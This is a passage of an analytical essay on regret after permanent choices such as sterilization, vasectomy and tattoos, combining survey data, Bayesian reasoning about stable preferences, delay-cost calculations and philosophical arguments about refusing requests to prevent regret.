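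Regret was also linked to partners in CREST. *Conflict in a Relationship Before Sterilization May Lead to Desire for Reversal* (Hollander, 2002) summarizes an analysis of 3,672 women in the study, 7% of whom expressed regret over five years. Women whose partner had wanted the sterilization more than they did were 2.7 times as likely to regret it as women who had felt much the same as their partner. Conflict in the relationship before the operation raised the risk by a similar amount. Women who chose sterilization because they had finished having children were less likely to regret it.

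The women in that analysis gave reasons such as wanting another child, losing a child, or medical problems, according to American Family Physician (2002). None said she had not understood that the operation was permanent. But Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of people who had read the American government's sterilization consent form still believed the operation was reversible.

In India, women sterilized young are only slightly more likely to regret it. *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India*, which uses a national survey from 2015–16, reports regret among 7.0% of women who had the operation before 25 and 6.5% of those who had it at 30 or later. Quality of care and the loss of a child made far more difference than age. Among women who rated their care as bad, 18% had regrets, compared with 8% of those who rated it very good. Regret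 was 15% among women who had lost a child since the operation, an event that no helper can predict, however well she knows the person asking.

### Vasectomy

In most studies, regret after vasectomy (surgery to block the tubes that carry sperm) is about as common as regret after female sterilization, or less common. The five-year analysis of CREST included 525 women whose husbands had a vasectomy, and 6% of these women came to think it was a poor choice. The researchers did not interview the husbands, so we can infer little from this figure about how many of the men regretted it.

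In *Definition of a European pre-vasectomy scoring system*, Degraeve, Tosco and colleagues (2025) surveyed 594 former vasectomy patients at three Belgian hospitals. Of these, 73 (12.3%) said they had some regret, and 32 had sought a reversal or assisted reproduction. Most of the 73 wanted a child, but 22 gave chronic testicular pain as a reason. The rates of regret and of seeking a reversal or assisted reproduction are probably too high for vasectomy patients in general, because the team deliberately contacted 71 men who had already had reversal surgery. Also, only half of the 1,200 men they approached took part, and dissatisfied men may have been more likely to reply.

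Men who had a vasectomy before age 35 had about three times the odds of regret. Men who scored high for impulsivity had roughly twice the odds, and those who believed contraception was their partner's job, or nobody's, had four times the odds. Childless men had no more regret than fathers. The team used such factors to build a score to identify men who should hear about freezing sperm or take more time to decide. It identified 98% of the men who had regrets, but also 47% of those who had none. Even if 12% of men regret a vasectomy, about four in five of the men the score flags would not regret it.

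Galano and colleagues found much less regret, in six of their 274 French patients (2.2%). Four of the six had changed partner. The partner had first suggested the vasectomy in four of the six cases, compared with 23% of cases without regret. This agrees with the findings on women, but it rests on four men. French law imposes a four-month wait, and the median follow-up was only about three years, whereas men with regret in the Belgian study had taken a median of four years to express it.

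Cleveland Clinic's *Study finds that childless men who received a vasectomy are unlikely to change* reports that researchers traced 53 of 68 childless patients over an average of six years and found that none had asked about restoring his fertility. With only 53 men, the true rate could still be about 5%. The men were also 39 on average, and for most of them the researchers only checked medical records, which would not show regret that a man kept to himself.

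Patients are getting younger, which makes all these figures less reliable as base rates. After the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, the vasectomy rate among men under 30 rose by 59%, according to a study cited in Healio's *Q&A* (2024). Single and childless men also had more vasectomies. It is too early to know how many of these men will regret the decision after 14 years.

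### Getting fertility back

The number of reversals is a poor measure of how seriously women regret sterilization. In the national survey, only 0.6% of the women who wanted a reversal had undergone one. But reversal is expensive, may not work, and is impossible for women who have had their tubes removed. The count also leaves out women who choose IVF instead.

Reversal surgery works better when the original sterilization used clips or rings than when it used an electric current, which destroys more of the tube. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, cites a Canadian study in which 73% of the youngest women conceived after a reversal, compared with 46% of those aged 34 to 49. Overall, 48% of the women in the study gave birth. In an Australian study of nearly 2,000 women, 40% had given birth within two years. Younger women can therefore often have a child after sterilization, though a blocked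 tube is still a serious obstacle. Some of those who succeed want only one more child, as 23% of the Canadian women later had another sterilization.

A woman who had both tubes removed at 27 and wanted a child at 31 would have a fair chance of having one through IVF, if she could pay for it or get it covered. At 43 her chance would be much lower, as it would be for a woman of that age who had never had the operation.

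Men have similar options. A surgeon can rejoin the tubes, or take sperm directly from the body for a laboratory to inject into an egg. According to the current American guideline, *Vasectomy* (Schlegel, Clark and colleagues, 2026), the best predictors of a successful reversal available before surgery are the years since the vasectomy and the ages of both partners. In the Belgian study, 25 of 36 reversals led to a pregnancy, as did 10 of 14 attempts at assisted reproduction. Freezing sperm beforehand costs less, but few men ever need the sample, and none of the 31 French patients who froze sperm had used it.

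### Tattoos

The usual estimate is that about one in five people with tattoos regrets at least one. Morlock and Morlock (2023), in *Think Before You Ink*, surveyed 3,033 American adults in 2017, and 18.2% of the 1,072 with tattoos regretted at least one. Pew Research Center's *32% of Americans have a tattoo* (2023) reports a share of 24% from a more recent survey with a better sample. That survey included 2,485 people with tattoos, from a panel recruited from randomly selected addresses. It asked whether they "ever" regretted any of their tattoos, so the 24% could include people whose regret was brief.

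Asking about satisfaction instead of regret gives a more positive result. When AARP, an American organization for older people, asked adults of all ages in December 2024 how satisfied they were with their tattoos, 75% said satisfied and 19% somewhat satisfied, leaving about 6% who were neither. Apparently, many people sometimes regret a tattoo but are content overall.

These rates are per person, and people often have several tattoos. Morlock and Morlock's participants had 3.6 on average. If each person with regrets regretted just one tattoo, about 5% of the tattoos were regretted. The man with the week-old design is deciding about a single tattoo, so his base rate is probably closer to 5% than to 18%, although people may regret first tattoos more often than later ones.

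Being drunk or high when getting the tattoo roughly tripled the odds of regret. So did getting it because of peer pressure, though that figure is uncertain because only 34 people gave that reason. Tripling the odds raises an 18% risk of regret to about 40%. Tattoos on the head, neck or hands doubled the odds, while a tattoo in memory of someone lowered them by about a third.

People who got their tattoos young were more likely to regret them. Morlock and Morlock found that, among people of the same age, each additional year with a tattoo raised the odds of regret by 8%, and those who had had a tattoo longer must have got it younger. *Myth busted people do not regret their tattoos*, a smaller YouGov poll from 2015, found a larger difference, with 38% of Americans who got their first tattoo before turning 21 regretting at least one, compared with 7% of those who started later. The poll included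 only 237 tattooed Americans, so the size of the gap is doubtful even if its direction is right.

The man's helper can at least check that he is sober and that the idea is his own. It is harder to say how much it matters that he has wanted the tattoo for only a week, because neither Pew nor Morlock and Morlock asked people how long they had wanted theirs before getting it.

Few people have tattoos removed. In Nielsen and Jöud (2025), *Tattoos in the general Swedish population*, 2% of 2,633 people who had ever had a tattoo reported laser removal. YouGov's *Tattoos* (2025) suggests that removal is more common in the United States, where 24% of adults said they have a tattoo and 3% said they used to have one. That would be about one in nine people who have ever been tattooed, but 3% of the sample is only about thirty people. Covering or reworking a tattoo is more common. AARP found that 16%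 of tattooed people had altered one.

The highest rates come from Saudi Arabia, where Mitwalli and Alfurayh (2024), in *Tattoo Regret, Complications, and Removal*, found that 58% of 181 people regretted a tattoo and 42.5% had tried to remove one. Of those who tried removal, 74% gave cultural reasons, which suggests how much regret can depend on other people's disapproval. But the participants were recruited through social media and most had tattooed eyebrows, so the results are a poor guide to how an American will feel about a picture tattooed on his arm. About 18% of participants had believed that a tattoo could be removed completely and later learned otherwise.

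### Kidney donors and gender-affirming surgery

Donating a kidney is permanent, and in follow-up surveys more than nine in ten living donors typically say they would do it again. But transplant teams screen donors carefully, and donors can usually see whom the kidney helped, so this result is a poor guide to decisions that people make alone and mainly for themselves.

Reviews of gender-affirming surgery usually report regret of about 1% or a few per cent. Critics doubt these figures because some clinics lost touch with a third or more of their patients, some studies counted regret only when a patient came back to ask for a reversal, and regret may take longer to appear than the studies lasted. Defenders reply that patients lose touch with clinics for ordinary reasons, such as moving house or finishing treatment, and that there is no good evidence that these patients are more likely to have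 regrets. They add that surgical studies often have incomplete follow-up, and that critics seldom raise this about other operations.

The possible error in a measured regret rate depends on how many patients are missing and how many of them have regrets. Suppose a clinic can trace 65 of 100 patients and finds regret in 1% of them. If the other 35 have regrets at the same rate, the true rate is 1%, but if a tenth of them have regrets, it is about 4%. The same uncertainty applies to sterilization, because 26% of the women who had the operation did not complete the follow-up in the five-year analysis of CREST.

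## What a stable record says about the chance of regret

A regret rate describes a group, and not everyone in the group shares the 27-year-old woman's ten-year record of wanting no children. If people who later regret sterilization seldom have such a record, her chance of regret is lower than the group's. How much lower depends on how common the record is among people who regret the operation and among people who don't.

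### From a group's rate to one person's chance

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 women about to have the operation will regret it, and that 15% of those 200 have a long and steady record of wanting it, compared with 60% of the other 800. Then 30 women with the record will regret the operation and 480 won't. A helper who meets one of these 510 women should put her chance of regret at 30 in 510, or 5.9%, instead of 20%.

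Odds give the same result faster. Before the helper knows about the record, the odds of regret are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The record is four times as common among women without regret, so finding it divides the odds by four. The new odds are 1 to 16, which is one chance in 17, or 5.9%. Statisticians call the factor of four a likelihood ratio. For women who have the record, the two shares affect the result only through this ratio, so shares of 5% and 20% would also have led to 5.9%.

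For women without the record, the chance of regret depends on the shares themselves, not only on their ratio. If 15% of the women who will regret the operation have the record, and 60% of those who won't, then 170 of the 490 women without it will regret the operation (35%). If the shares are 5% and 20%, 190 of 830 will (23%), which is barely above the 20% rate for the whole group. Lacking a long record is therefore only weak evidence of future regret when few people have one.

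The factor of four is an assumption. If the true factor were two, the 20% would fall only to 11%, and if it were ten, to 2.4%. Nobody seems to have measured it directly. To measure it, researchers would have to ask people before surgery how long they had wanted the operation, and years later compare those who regretted it with those who didn't. A project listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, had roughly the right design, with plans to interview husbands and wives several weeks before a sterilization and again one and two years afterwards. But its stated aim was to study how couples decided and how spouses influenced each other. Miller and Shain (2008), in *Married women and contraceptive sterilization*, interviewed 255 women about to have their tubes tied and 167 whose husbands were about to have a vasectomy, to find out what was associated with ambivalence before surgery. Ambivalence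 doesn't show how long someone has wanted an operation, since a person can have mixed feelings about it for ten years.

The closest measurements come from family medicine. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (2016), Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues studied 258 Canadian patients who had just made a decision with their doctor, such as whether to take a medication or accept a referral. Straight after the consultation, the patients filled in a questionnaire on decisional conflict, meaning how unsure, uninformed or unsupported they felt. Two weeks later, researchers phoned them to measure regret. Of the patients with moderate to strong regret, 39.3% had experienced serious conflict, compared with 10.2% of those with no regret, a ratio of 3.9.

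That figure is close to the assumed factor of four, but it measures how much doubt should raise the estimate of regret. For a confident person, a helper needs to know how much the absence of doubt should lower it. Of the patients without regret, 89.8% had no serious conflict, compared with 60.7% of those with moderate to strong regret, a ratio of only 1.5. With a base rate of 20%, doubt would raise the chance of regret to 49%, while confidence would lower it to about 14%. If sterilization is similar, hesitation is a much stronger signal than certainty.

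These ratios rest on 28 patients with moderate to strong regret, they leave out the many with mild regret, and two weeks is a short follow-up. But the study did measure conflict before regret, which is the right order. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients* measured both together in cancer patients after treatment, and the researchers warn that doubt remaining at that point may partly be the same thing as regret.

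### Counting the same evidence twice

The 20% is also the wrong starting point for the woman of 27, who has no children. It is roughly the CREST rate for all women who had the operation at 30 or younger, whereas *Poststerilization regret* gives 6.3% for those who had never given birth. Going from 20.3% to 6.3% divides the odds of regret by 3.8, so knowing that she has no children already lowers the estimated odds about as much as the assumed record would.

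A long record lowers her chance of regret from 6.3% to 1.7% only if, among young childless women who get the operation, such a record is still four times as common in those who won't regret it as in those who will. The ratio may well be smaller, because the childless women in CREST who got past reluctant surgeons had probably wanted the operation for a long time, whether or not they regretted it later. If 90% of the women without regret and 75% of those with regret had a long record, the ratio is 1.2 and her chance falls only to 5.3%, because the surgeons' screening would already have built most of the record's effect into the 6.3% base rate.

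### Why ten years are not ten observations

Suppose women who won't regret sterilization are 1.5 times as likely to say "I want no children" on a given occasion as women who will. Someone might multiply ten factors of 1.5, one for each year, and get 58, which would cut a 20% chance of regret to 0.4%.

The multiplication is invalid because the yearly statements are not independent tests. Suppose a woman will want a child at 33, after meeting a particular man. From 17 to 27 she says "no" every year, as would a woman who will never want one, so her last "no" distinguishes the two no better than her first did. The same temperament, beliefs and circumstances produce all her answers, and she also remembers what she said last time.

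Under a standard formula, n answers with a correlation of r between any two carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Ten years of repetition would then lower the 20% to about 13%.

How long a preference has lasted is useful evidence for a helper, because people who change easily are more likely to have dropped it already. Suppose 100 girls want no children at 17. In this invented example, half of them have a 20% chance of dropping the wish in any year, and the other half have a 1% chance. After one year, 45% of those who still have the wish are from the changeable half, but after ten years only 11% are. The chance that someone who still has the wish will drop it within the next fifteen years falls from 51% to 23%. This reasoning holds only if something happens in those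 ten years that would make a changeable person change, and a wish can easily last a decade without that happening.

### What tests a wish

The early years of the woman's record probably count least. Rackin and Bachrach, who think most teenagers answer from general images of family life, tested this idea on American women who had never married and had no children when the survey began in 1979. Family background hardly explained how many children these women expected. Adding each woman's view of the ideal number of children "for a family" raised the model's fit from 0.029 to 0.253, where 1 is perfect. Many of the young women seem to have been reporting what a family should look like. Only about a quarter ended up with exactly the number of children they had first expected.

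The women's forecasts became more accurate after marriage and after a first birth. The estimated chance that a woman's expectation would match her final number of children was 40.0% at the last interview before marriage, 43.1% at the first interview after the wedding and 46.6% at the next. Around a first birth, it rose from 43.2% to 48.0% and then 51.4%, although part of that gain is automatic, since a mother can no longer end up with no children. Finishing education brought no improvement. Accuracy had been flat before marriage and before the first birth, which suggests that the events helped and not just the passing of time. The gains are modest, and predicting an exact number is harder than predicting whether one will have any children. Still, a "no" to having children is better evidence from a woman of 25 who lives with a man she might have them with than from a girl of 17.

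New relationships are a good test of whether a preference is stable, because many people's plans change when they start one. In *From Dating to Marriage*, Dierker, Ophir and Hiekel (2026) used a German panel of 14,560 people to compare whether the same person intended to have a child, or another child, within the next two years before and after a change of partnership. Among single people, the share who intended to was flat before they started dating someone. It rose by about four percentage points in the first six months of the relationship and was six to seven points higher after one to two years. The rise appeared only in relationships that lasted at least five years. For people who married, intentions rose before the wedding but not after it.

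Like the three-year question in the European panel, the German question can't distinguish people who want no children from people who want them later. But the study does show which experiences a helper should look for in a record. A few short relationships test the wish less than one long one, and a woman who has been single since school has hardly tested it in this way. An increase of six or seven points also means that most people's answers stayed the same after a lasting relationship.

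Asking on separate occasions also matters, because many people waver without telling anyone. Rachel Jones of the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organization, analysed a panel of 2,353 women aged 18 to 39 who answered the same questions three times in 2012 and 2013. In *Are Uncertain Fertility Intentions a Temporary or Long-term Outlook?* (2016), she reports that 39% were unsure at least once whether they wanted a child or another child, but only 9% were unsure all three times. So at least three in ten women were sure on one occasion and unsure on another within about a year, and a single survey could have recorded them as either.

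Resistance from other people also tests whether a preference is stable. Paddy McQueen recounts the case of Holly Brockwell, who wrote in the *Guardian* in 2015 about her attempts to get sterilized on Britain's National Health Service. Doctors turned her down at 26 and three more times over the next three years, telling her that she was too young and would regret it. She could have let the matter drop after each refusal, so her fourth request is stronger evidence of a stable preference than a fourth yearly answer to a survey would be. Pressure in favour of the operation weakens the evidence. If a woman's husband has wanted her sterilized for years, her own steady agreement may only show that his view hasn't changed.

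Whether an experience tests a preference depends on the person's reasons for it. Suppose a woman wants no children because her job keeps her at sea for ten months a year. Her saying so for ten years on board is little evidence of what she would want ashore, and a year in an office would show more than another five voyages. If her reason is that she isn't interested in children, changing jobs wouldn't test that preference, but looking after her sister's baby for a month might. A death in the family can be a test for someone whose reasons involve her parents.

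Finally, a record of not wanting children bears on only part of the risk. In the Canadian survey of sterilized people, about a third or more of those with regret had some reason other than wanting a child. If the same holds for the woman of 27, about 2.1 of her 6.3 percentage points come from things like pain or complications, which her ten years of not wanting children does not reduce. Even if her record cut the other 4.2 points by a factor of four, to about 1.1, her total risk would still be 3.2%. To lower the rest, she would need a record of wanting the operation itself, for instance having read about the side effects two years ago and still wanting it. If the old CREST figure still holds, 3% to 6% seems a fair estimate for her. This is below 20% mostly because she has no children, and her record lowers it fairly little.

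### How a record misleads

The woman's message to the assistant relies on her memory, and people tend to remember their past selves as more like their present selves than they were, as the students in Molouki and colleagues' study did. A woman who is convinced today may forget that she looked at prams when she was 22. If women who will regret the operation and women who won't both remember ten steady years, their accounts don't help to tell them apart. A diary, a doctor's note from 2019 or a friend who was there would be better evidence.

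A steady record may also reflect a lack of options. In *Changes in Family Size Intentions Across Young Adulthood*, Liefbroer (2008) questioned Dutch people six times over 18 years. He started from the theory that people who can't reach a goal protect themselves by giving it up, sometimes before the deadline has passed. Among those born in 1961, women intended to have 2.42 children on average at 26 and 2.01 at 39. By 44, 42% of the women and 48% of the men had the number they intended at 26, and most of the others had fewer. Participants without a partner intended fewer children than married ones, and the gap widened with age.

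Some of that gap must arise because people who want children are keener to marry. But if people can talk themselves out of wanting children when they have no partner, some stable preferences against having children began that way, and the wish for a child could return with the right partner. A helper could ask what else was happening in the person's life when they first decided against children. If a woman made that decision after a painful divorce and has been single since, her record is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

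Public commitment is harder to judge. Someone who has argued with her parents every Christmas about not wanting children, or written about it under her own name, would find it embarrassing to change her mind, and might go on saying "no" after she had begun to doubt it. Her later statements are then weaker evidence of what she wants than her earlier ones. But a commitment can also make a wish last. She may choose childless friends and a partner who feels the same, and build a life that a child would disrupt. In that case her statements still reflect what she wants, and her chance of regret is lower.

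### When waiting pays

A helper who is unsure about a record can suggest waiting for a better one. Let p be the chance of regret if the person goes ahead now. Among people who would regret going ahead, let d be the share who would change their minds during the delay. Let R be the loss from regret and c the loss from the delay. Waiting spares a share p × d of people from regret, so it avoids an average loss of p × d × R per person. Everyone who waits bears c, including the large majority who would never have regretted the decision. Waiting is worthwhile if p × d × R is greater than c.

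Of these, d is the hardest to estimate. One clue is how soon regret appears after surgery. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), an early report on 5,022 women in CREST, found that 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. Over five years the figure in CREST was about 7%, and it kept rising. If people changed their minds before surgery about as fast as they came to regret it afterwards, a year's delay would catch less than a third of the regret of the first five years, and a smaller share of the total. The report also found that nearly all the characteristics it examined were more closely linked to regret at one year than at two, so what a helper can observe beforehand seems to lose some of its predictive value quite quickly.

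Much of the later regret about sterilization has causes that no waiting period can reveal. *Understanding Sterilization Regret in the United States*, which used data from the 2006–2010 national survey, links a higher risk of regret to relationships that ended or began after the operation. Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, requires a 30-day wait. That is too short to reveal many of these changes, and Chiang and colleagues point out that it gives poorer patients less control over when they have the operation.

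A short delay can help far more when someone has had no time to think. Boufettal, Mahdaoui and Samouh (2014), in *Facteurs déterminants le regret après ligature tubaire*, studied 52 women in Casablanca, most of whom had their tubes tied during a caesarean. Thirty had taken 20 minutes or less to decide, and 25 regretted it. Twelve of those 25 regretted it for religious reasons, and according to the researchers, they hadn't known beforehand that their religion forbade permanent contraception. They might have learned this if they'd had a day at home and one conversation. The study is small and doesn't compare quick deciders with slow ones, so it can't show how much regret a delay would have prevented.

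The table applies the formula to both requests, each with a long and a short history. For the woman's ten-year wish, p is close to the CREST figure for childless women. For the man, p is the estimated regret rate for tattoos, about 5%, adjusted up for a new wish and down for an old one. The remaining values are guesses.

| Request | Delay | p | d | Waiting pays if R is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
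| Sterilization, wanted for ten years | One year | 6% | 10% | 167 × c |
| Sterilization, wanted for a week | One year | 15% | 40% | 17 × c |
| Tattoo, wanted for a week | One month | 10% | 30% | 33 × c |
| Tattoo, wanted since school | One month | 3% | 5% | 667 × c |

On these numbers, a year's delay would save 6 in 1,000 women like her from regret. Whether that is worth it depends largely on her contraception. Let R be how bad regretting the operation would be for her, and suppose an unwanted pregnancy would be equally bad. Waiting a year then reduces her expected harm from regret by 0.006 × R. If her contraception has a 1% chance of failing during that year, the risk of pregnancy adds 0.01 × R, so waiting is a mistake however large R is. If the chance of failure is 1 in 500, the risk adds 0.002 × R, and waiting is worthwhile if side effects, worry and all the other burdens of the delay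 come to less than 0.004 × R.

The formula leaves out women who give up the operation during the delay but would have been glad to have had it. If just 1% of the women who would have had no regrets did this, they would outnumber the women whom waiting saves from regret by about 9 to 6 in every 1,000. They can ask again later, so each of them loses less than a woman who regrets an operation, but people who suggest a delay seldom count them.

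The man with the week-old design has more reason to wait. A month's delay is worthwhile if regretting the tattoo would be worse for him than going 33 months without one he wanted, and for a large piece on the forearm it probably would be. If the artist is in town only this Saturday, c is higher and the answer could change. If he is drunk, the case for waiting is much stronger, because the tripled odds that Morlock and Morlock found would raise a 5% chance of regret to 14%. If half of the men who would regret the tattoo decided against it by morning, waiting one night would spare 7 in 100 such men that regret, with almost no downside.

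A long record weakens the case for waiting in two ways, because it lowers both d and p. In the invented group of girls who wanted no children at 17, 9% of those who have kept the wish for one year will drop it during the next, compared with 3% of those who have kept it for ten. The woman of 27 has in effect already done most of the waiting a cautious helper would ask for, provided that those ten years tested her wish.

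## Whether later regret shows that a choice was wrong

The doctors who refused to sterilize Holly Brockwell told her that she would regret it, and the woman of 27 may hear the same. On its own this is only a prediction, and it takes two more claims to make it a reason for refusing. In full, the argument runs:

1. If she has the operation, she will probably regret it.
2. If she comes to regret it, the choice was bad for her.
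3. A helper should not assist with what is bad for the person asking.

If all three are true, the surgeon should refuse, and so perhaps should anyone she asks to help with the letter.

### Whether regret is likely

Taken literally, the prediction is false for both requests, because "probably" normally means more than half the time. The estimate for her was 3% to 6%, and even among all the women in CREST who had the operation at 30 or younger, only about 20% ever expressed regret. Mertes (2017) points out in *The role of anticipated decision regret and the patient's best interest* that most women don't regret sterilization, at whatever age they have it. For a single tattoo, the regret rate is closer to 5%.

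A surgeon could say instead that the risk of regret is too high for something permanent. That worry is reasonable, but the surgeon must also consider the risk of refusing. In *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, Howard (2022) describes someone who is considering buying a house and expects to regret it. Renting is also expensive and stressful, so she may well regret that too, and her expected regret about buying isn't enough by itself to decide against it. Likewise, McQueen (2019), in *A Defence of Voluntary Sterilisation*, notes that a woman can regret not having been sterilized, for instance after an unwanted pregnancy.

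Surgeons are badly placed to compare regret after sterilization with regret after being refused it. A woman who regrets her operation may come back to ask for a reversal, while a woman they turned away who then became pregnant has probably gone elsewhere. People also seem to expect more regret from acting than from not acting. Howard describes studies in which parents who were reluctant to vaccinate their children predicted that they would feel worse if a vaccine harmed the child than if going without it did similar harm. A surgeon might fear the regret of a patient he operated on more than the equal regret of one he refused, though these studies didn't test surgeons.

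### When nearly everyone regrets it

*Denying services to prevent regret* gives a more careful defence of refusal. It sets a much stricter condition, which requires that the vast majority of past recipients regretted the choice.

There is a good case for requiring that regret be common before it counts as evidence that a choice was wrong. Howard repeats an example from Kate Greasley's work on abortion and regret, in which 80% of the people who buy a certain car regret it. The most likely explanation for so much regret is a fault in the car, such as a collapse in its resale price, and a buyer with ordinary tastes should expect to mind it too. If only 5% of buyers regretted the purchase, the cause could just as easily be something unrelated to the car, such as losing their jobs.

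A very high regret rate would also outweigh a good stability record. Suppose again that a long record is four times as common among people who won't regret a choice as among people who will. If 80% of recipients regret the choice, a person with such a record still has a 50% chance of regretting it, and if 90% do, her chance is 69%.

But the condition is far from met for either the woman or the man. Even the highest regret rates, 58% in the Saudi tattoo survey and about half in the Casablanca sterilization study, fall well short of a vast majority, and both come from small and unusual samples. The share of childless women who wanted a reversal was higher, at roughly seven in ten, but that estimate is based on only about thirty women.

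Even if a service met the condition, refusing might not be the best response. In Howard's car example, other people's regret matters because it is evidence that something is wrong with the car. A buyer who already knows that the price will collapse, and doesn't care, learns nothing more from hearing that 80% regretted buying the car. So a seller who knows the fault can tell the buyer about it instead of refusing to sell. Howard thinks this doesn't work for choices that change what a person values, because she may not yet be able to care about what she will later mind.

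### What regret is evidence of

Suppose the woman has the operation and regrets it at 36. Whether her regret shows that she chose badly depends partly on how we define regret. Howard defines it as painful self-reproach about a bad choice and its consequences, with a wish to undo the choice and an intention to act differently next time. Howard takes this definition, with one change, from the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who holds that regret is warranted only if the person really made a mistake. Howard thinks it can also be warranted when a reasonable risk turned out badly.

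Howard gives the example of a lottery ticket that costs $5 and has a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars. The ticket is worth $10 on average, so selling it for $20 is a good deal. If it then wins, the seller will wish he had kept it, and it would be strange to tell him he has nothing to regret. But selling it was not a mistake, and he should accept the same offer for another such ticket.

The argument for refusal uses "regret" in both a broad and a narrow sense. The prediction that she will regret her choice is based on surveys that count everyone who wishes they had chosen differently, whether or not they made a mistake. But only regret over a real mistake shows that she chose badly. The rate of that kind of regret must be lower than the surveys report, perhaps much lower, since the reasons that women gave in CREST included losing a child and wanting another one.

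McQueen (2017), in *Autonomy, age and sterilisation requests*, uses this difference to defend such choices. McQueen argues that adults who are competent to decide should be free to make choices they might later regret, provided the choice is justified when they make it. The woman's decision at 27 rests on what she wants and knows then. If she meets someone at 35 and wants a child with him, that later change doesn't mean she decided carelessly at 27.

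A surgeon might reply that he wants the patient's life to go well, and that if she is miserable at 36, it is little comfort that she reasoned well. This is a better way to understand the claim that her choice was bad for her. But her regret is fallible evidence for that claim too, because she can only imagine the life she would have had without the operation. She may picture a healthy child and a happy marriage when she would have had a divorce and a custody dispute. She may also be right that the operation made her life worse, but we can't determine that from her regret.

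It's less clear whether someone could reasonably regret a choice that was right and turned out for the best. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers whether torture might be so horrible that the victim could reasonably wish to undo even the right choice that led to it. She doubts it. For example, a victim whose torture was needed to save her child's life could not reasonably regret the choice. Harman leaves open whether any other aversion could make such regret reasonable. The case against refusal doesn't depend on the answer, since the lottery ticket example already shows that people can reasonably regret good decisions.

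Sometimes regret is foreseeable because something is wrong with the decision now. McQueen agrees that a surgeon may refuse a woman who asks for sterilization while planning to have children later, or who thinks the operation is easy to reverse. She will very likely regret it, but the surgeon can see the problem by asking her how the operation fits with her plans, without needing a regret rate.

### Stigma, pain and the rest of a life

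Some regret may come from other people's attitudes. McQueen discusses pronatalism, the view that having children is central to a woman's life and happiness. A childless woman who hears for years that she has missed the best thing in life may start to believe it, and the expectation that she will regret the operation may help cause the regret. If so, doctors who warn every young woman about regret are causing a little of it. McQueen offers this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how much regret it explains.

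Stigma makes regret weaker evidence that the operation was a mistake, but it doesn't make the regret hurt less. If the woman's family will pity her at every wedding, that pain counts against the operation, even if it is unfair. Howard's discussion suggests that such pain can break a tie, as when someone can't decide whether to leave a secure job for a once-in-a-lifetime chance and knows that passing it up would keep bothering her. It seems too small to settle a decision about having children. And if pain were all that mattered, relieving it later would be as good an answer as giving up the operation.

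Regret is also only one part of how well a life goes. Mertes argues that doctors who focus on it overlook future well-being, and that women who choose to have no children are likely to lead happier and more gratifying lives than parents. McQueen cites a study of 72 women in which those who had chosen to be childless had higher well-being and fewer regrets than the mothers. These comparisons can't show that the 27-year-old woman would be happier without children, because women who choose childlessness differ from mothers in many other ways. The average would also be little help to her if she turned out to be an exception. But the comparisons are evidence against a doctor's assumption that she will be unhappy.

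The comparison should also include the benefits of the operation. Annily Campbell interviewed 23 childless women who had been sterilized, and only one regretted it. The sample is too small to estimate the rate of regret, but many of the women told Campbell they felt relieved after living with a constant fear of pregnancy. A woman could enjoy nine years without that fear, then feel regret for two years, and still be better off overall. A survey in the tenth year would count her among the women who regretted the operation.

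### Helping with what may be a mistake

Even if the operation would be bad for her, it doesn't follow that nobody should help. People help a friend move in with someone even when they distrust that person, and they proofread applications for jobs they think their friends will hate. They may voice their doubts first. Most of us would find it odd if a friend refused to help us move because he expected us to be unhappy in the new flat.

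A surgeon does more than carry a box, and can decline some requests, but McQueen's reply still has some force in surgery. Respecting someone as a person who runs her own life includes letting her take risks with it. McQueen quotes the bioethicist Cristina Richie, who wrote that "regret is the competent woman's burden, not the doctor's". This slightly overstates the point, since a doctor who foresees a serious injury can't dismiss it just because the patient will bear it. Richie's claim is more convincing when the loss depends on what the patient will come to want, because she can predict that at least as well as the doctor can.

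The rule against helping someone do what is bad for them is also incomplete. If the surgeon refuses and his patient spends ten years afraid of pregnancy, that is bad for her too. A rule that counts only the harm he assists with will favour refusal almost regardless of the facts.

### Who gets the warning

If likely regret is a good reason to question someone's choice, it should apply to every serious and permanent choice. Mertes compares sterilization with fertility treatment. Doctors urge women who ask for sterilization to consider future regret, and sometimes refuse them, but don't urge women seeking help to conceive to reconsider parenthood. Lanphier and Fyfe (2025) likewise write in *Transformative Experiences, Anticipatory Regret, and Informed Consent* that they know of no practice of telling fertility patients about research on parents who regret having children.

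Mertes accepts that part of the difference is fair, because regret is probably more common after sterilization. That may well be true, but the comparison is unreliable because parents have strong reasons not to admit regret, even to a researcher. McQueen goes further, suggesting that requests for IVF deserve more scrutiny because having a child changes a woman's life, whereas sterilization lets her carry on as she is. This overlooks that sterilization also takes away an option, even if she isn't using it.

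A consistent policy would question people more when their wish is new or untested, whether they want a child or want never to have one. Many fertility patients have already tried for a year or more to conceive, so another defence of asking them fewer questions is that their wish has had some testing. If that is a good reason, it also applies to a woman who has wanted never to have a child through ten years and a break-up.

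Doctors may also treat men and women differently. McQueen cites evidence that they approve men's requests for sterilization more often, even after accounting for age and number of children, but adds that there is very little information on men's requests and that vasectomy is easier to reverse. Doctors also take the partner's opinion into account. In a survey of American doctors that McQueen describes, 70% were likely to discourage a 26-year-old mother of one from sterilization if her husband disagreed with it, compared with 42% if he agreed. This difference could reflect deference to husbands or a sensible response to risk, since regret was more common in CREST when there had been conflict in the relationship before the operation.

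Researchers may also draw different conclusions from similar rates of regret in men and women. Lanphier and Fyfe report that a paper on vasectomy found a rate similar to the one Danvers and Evans found for female sterilization. The vasectomy paper called regret "very rare" and recommended no counselling about it, while Danvers and Evans wanted doctors to stress how unpredictable future desires are. But Danvers and Evans found that about 10% of women had had a reversal or definitely wanted one, which few people would call very rare. Perhaps the rates weren't so similar, and the researchers had some reason to reach different conclusions.

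### Asking oneself and being asked

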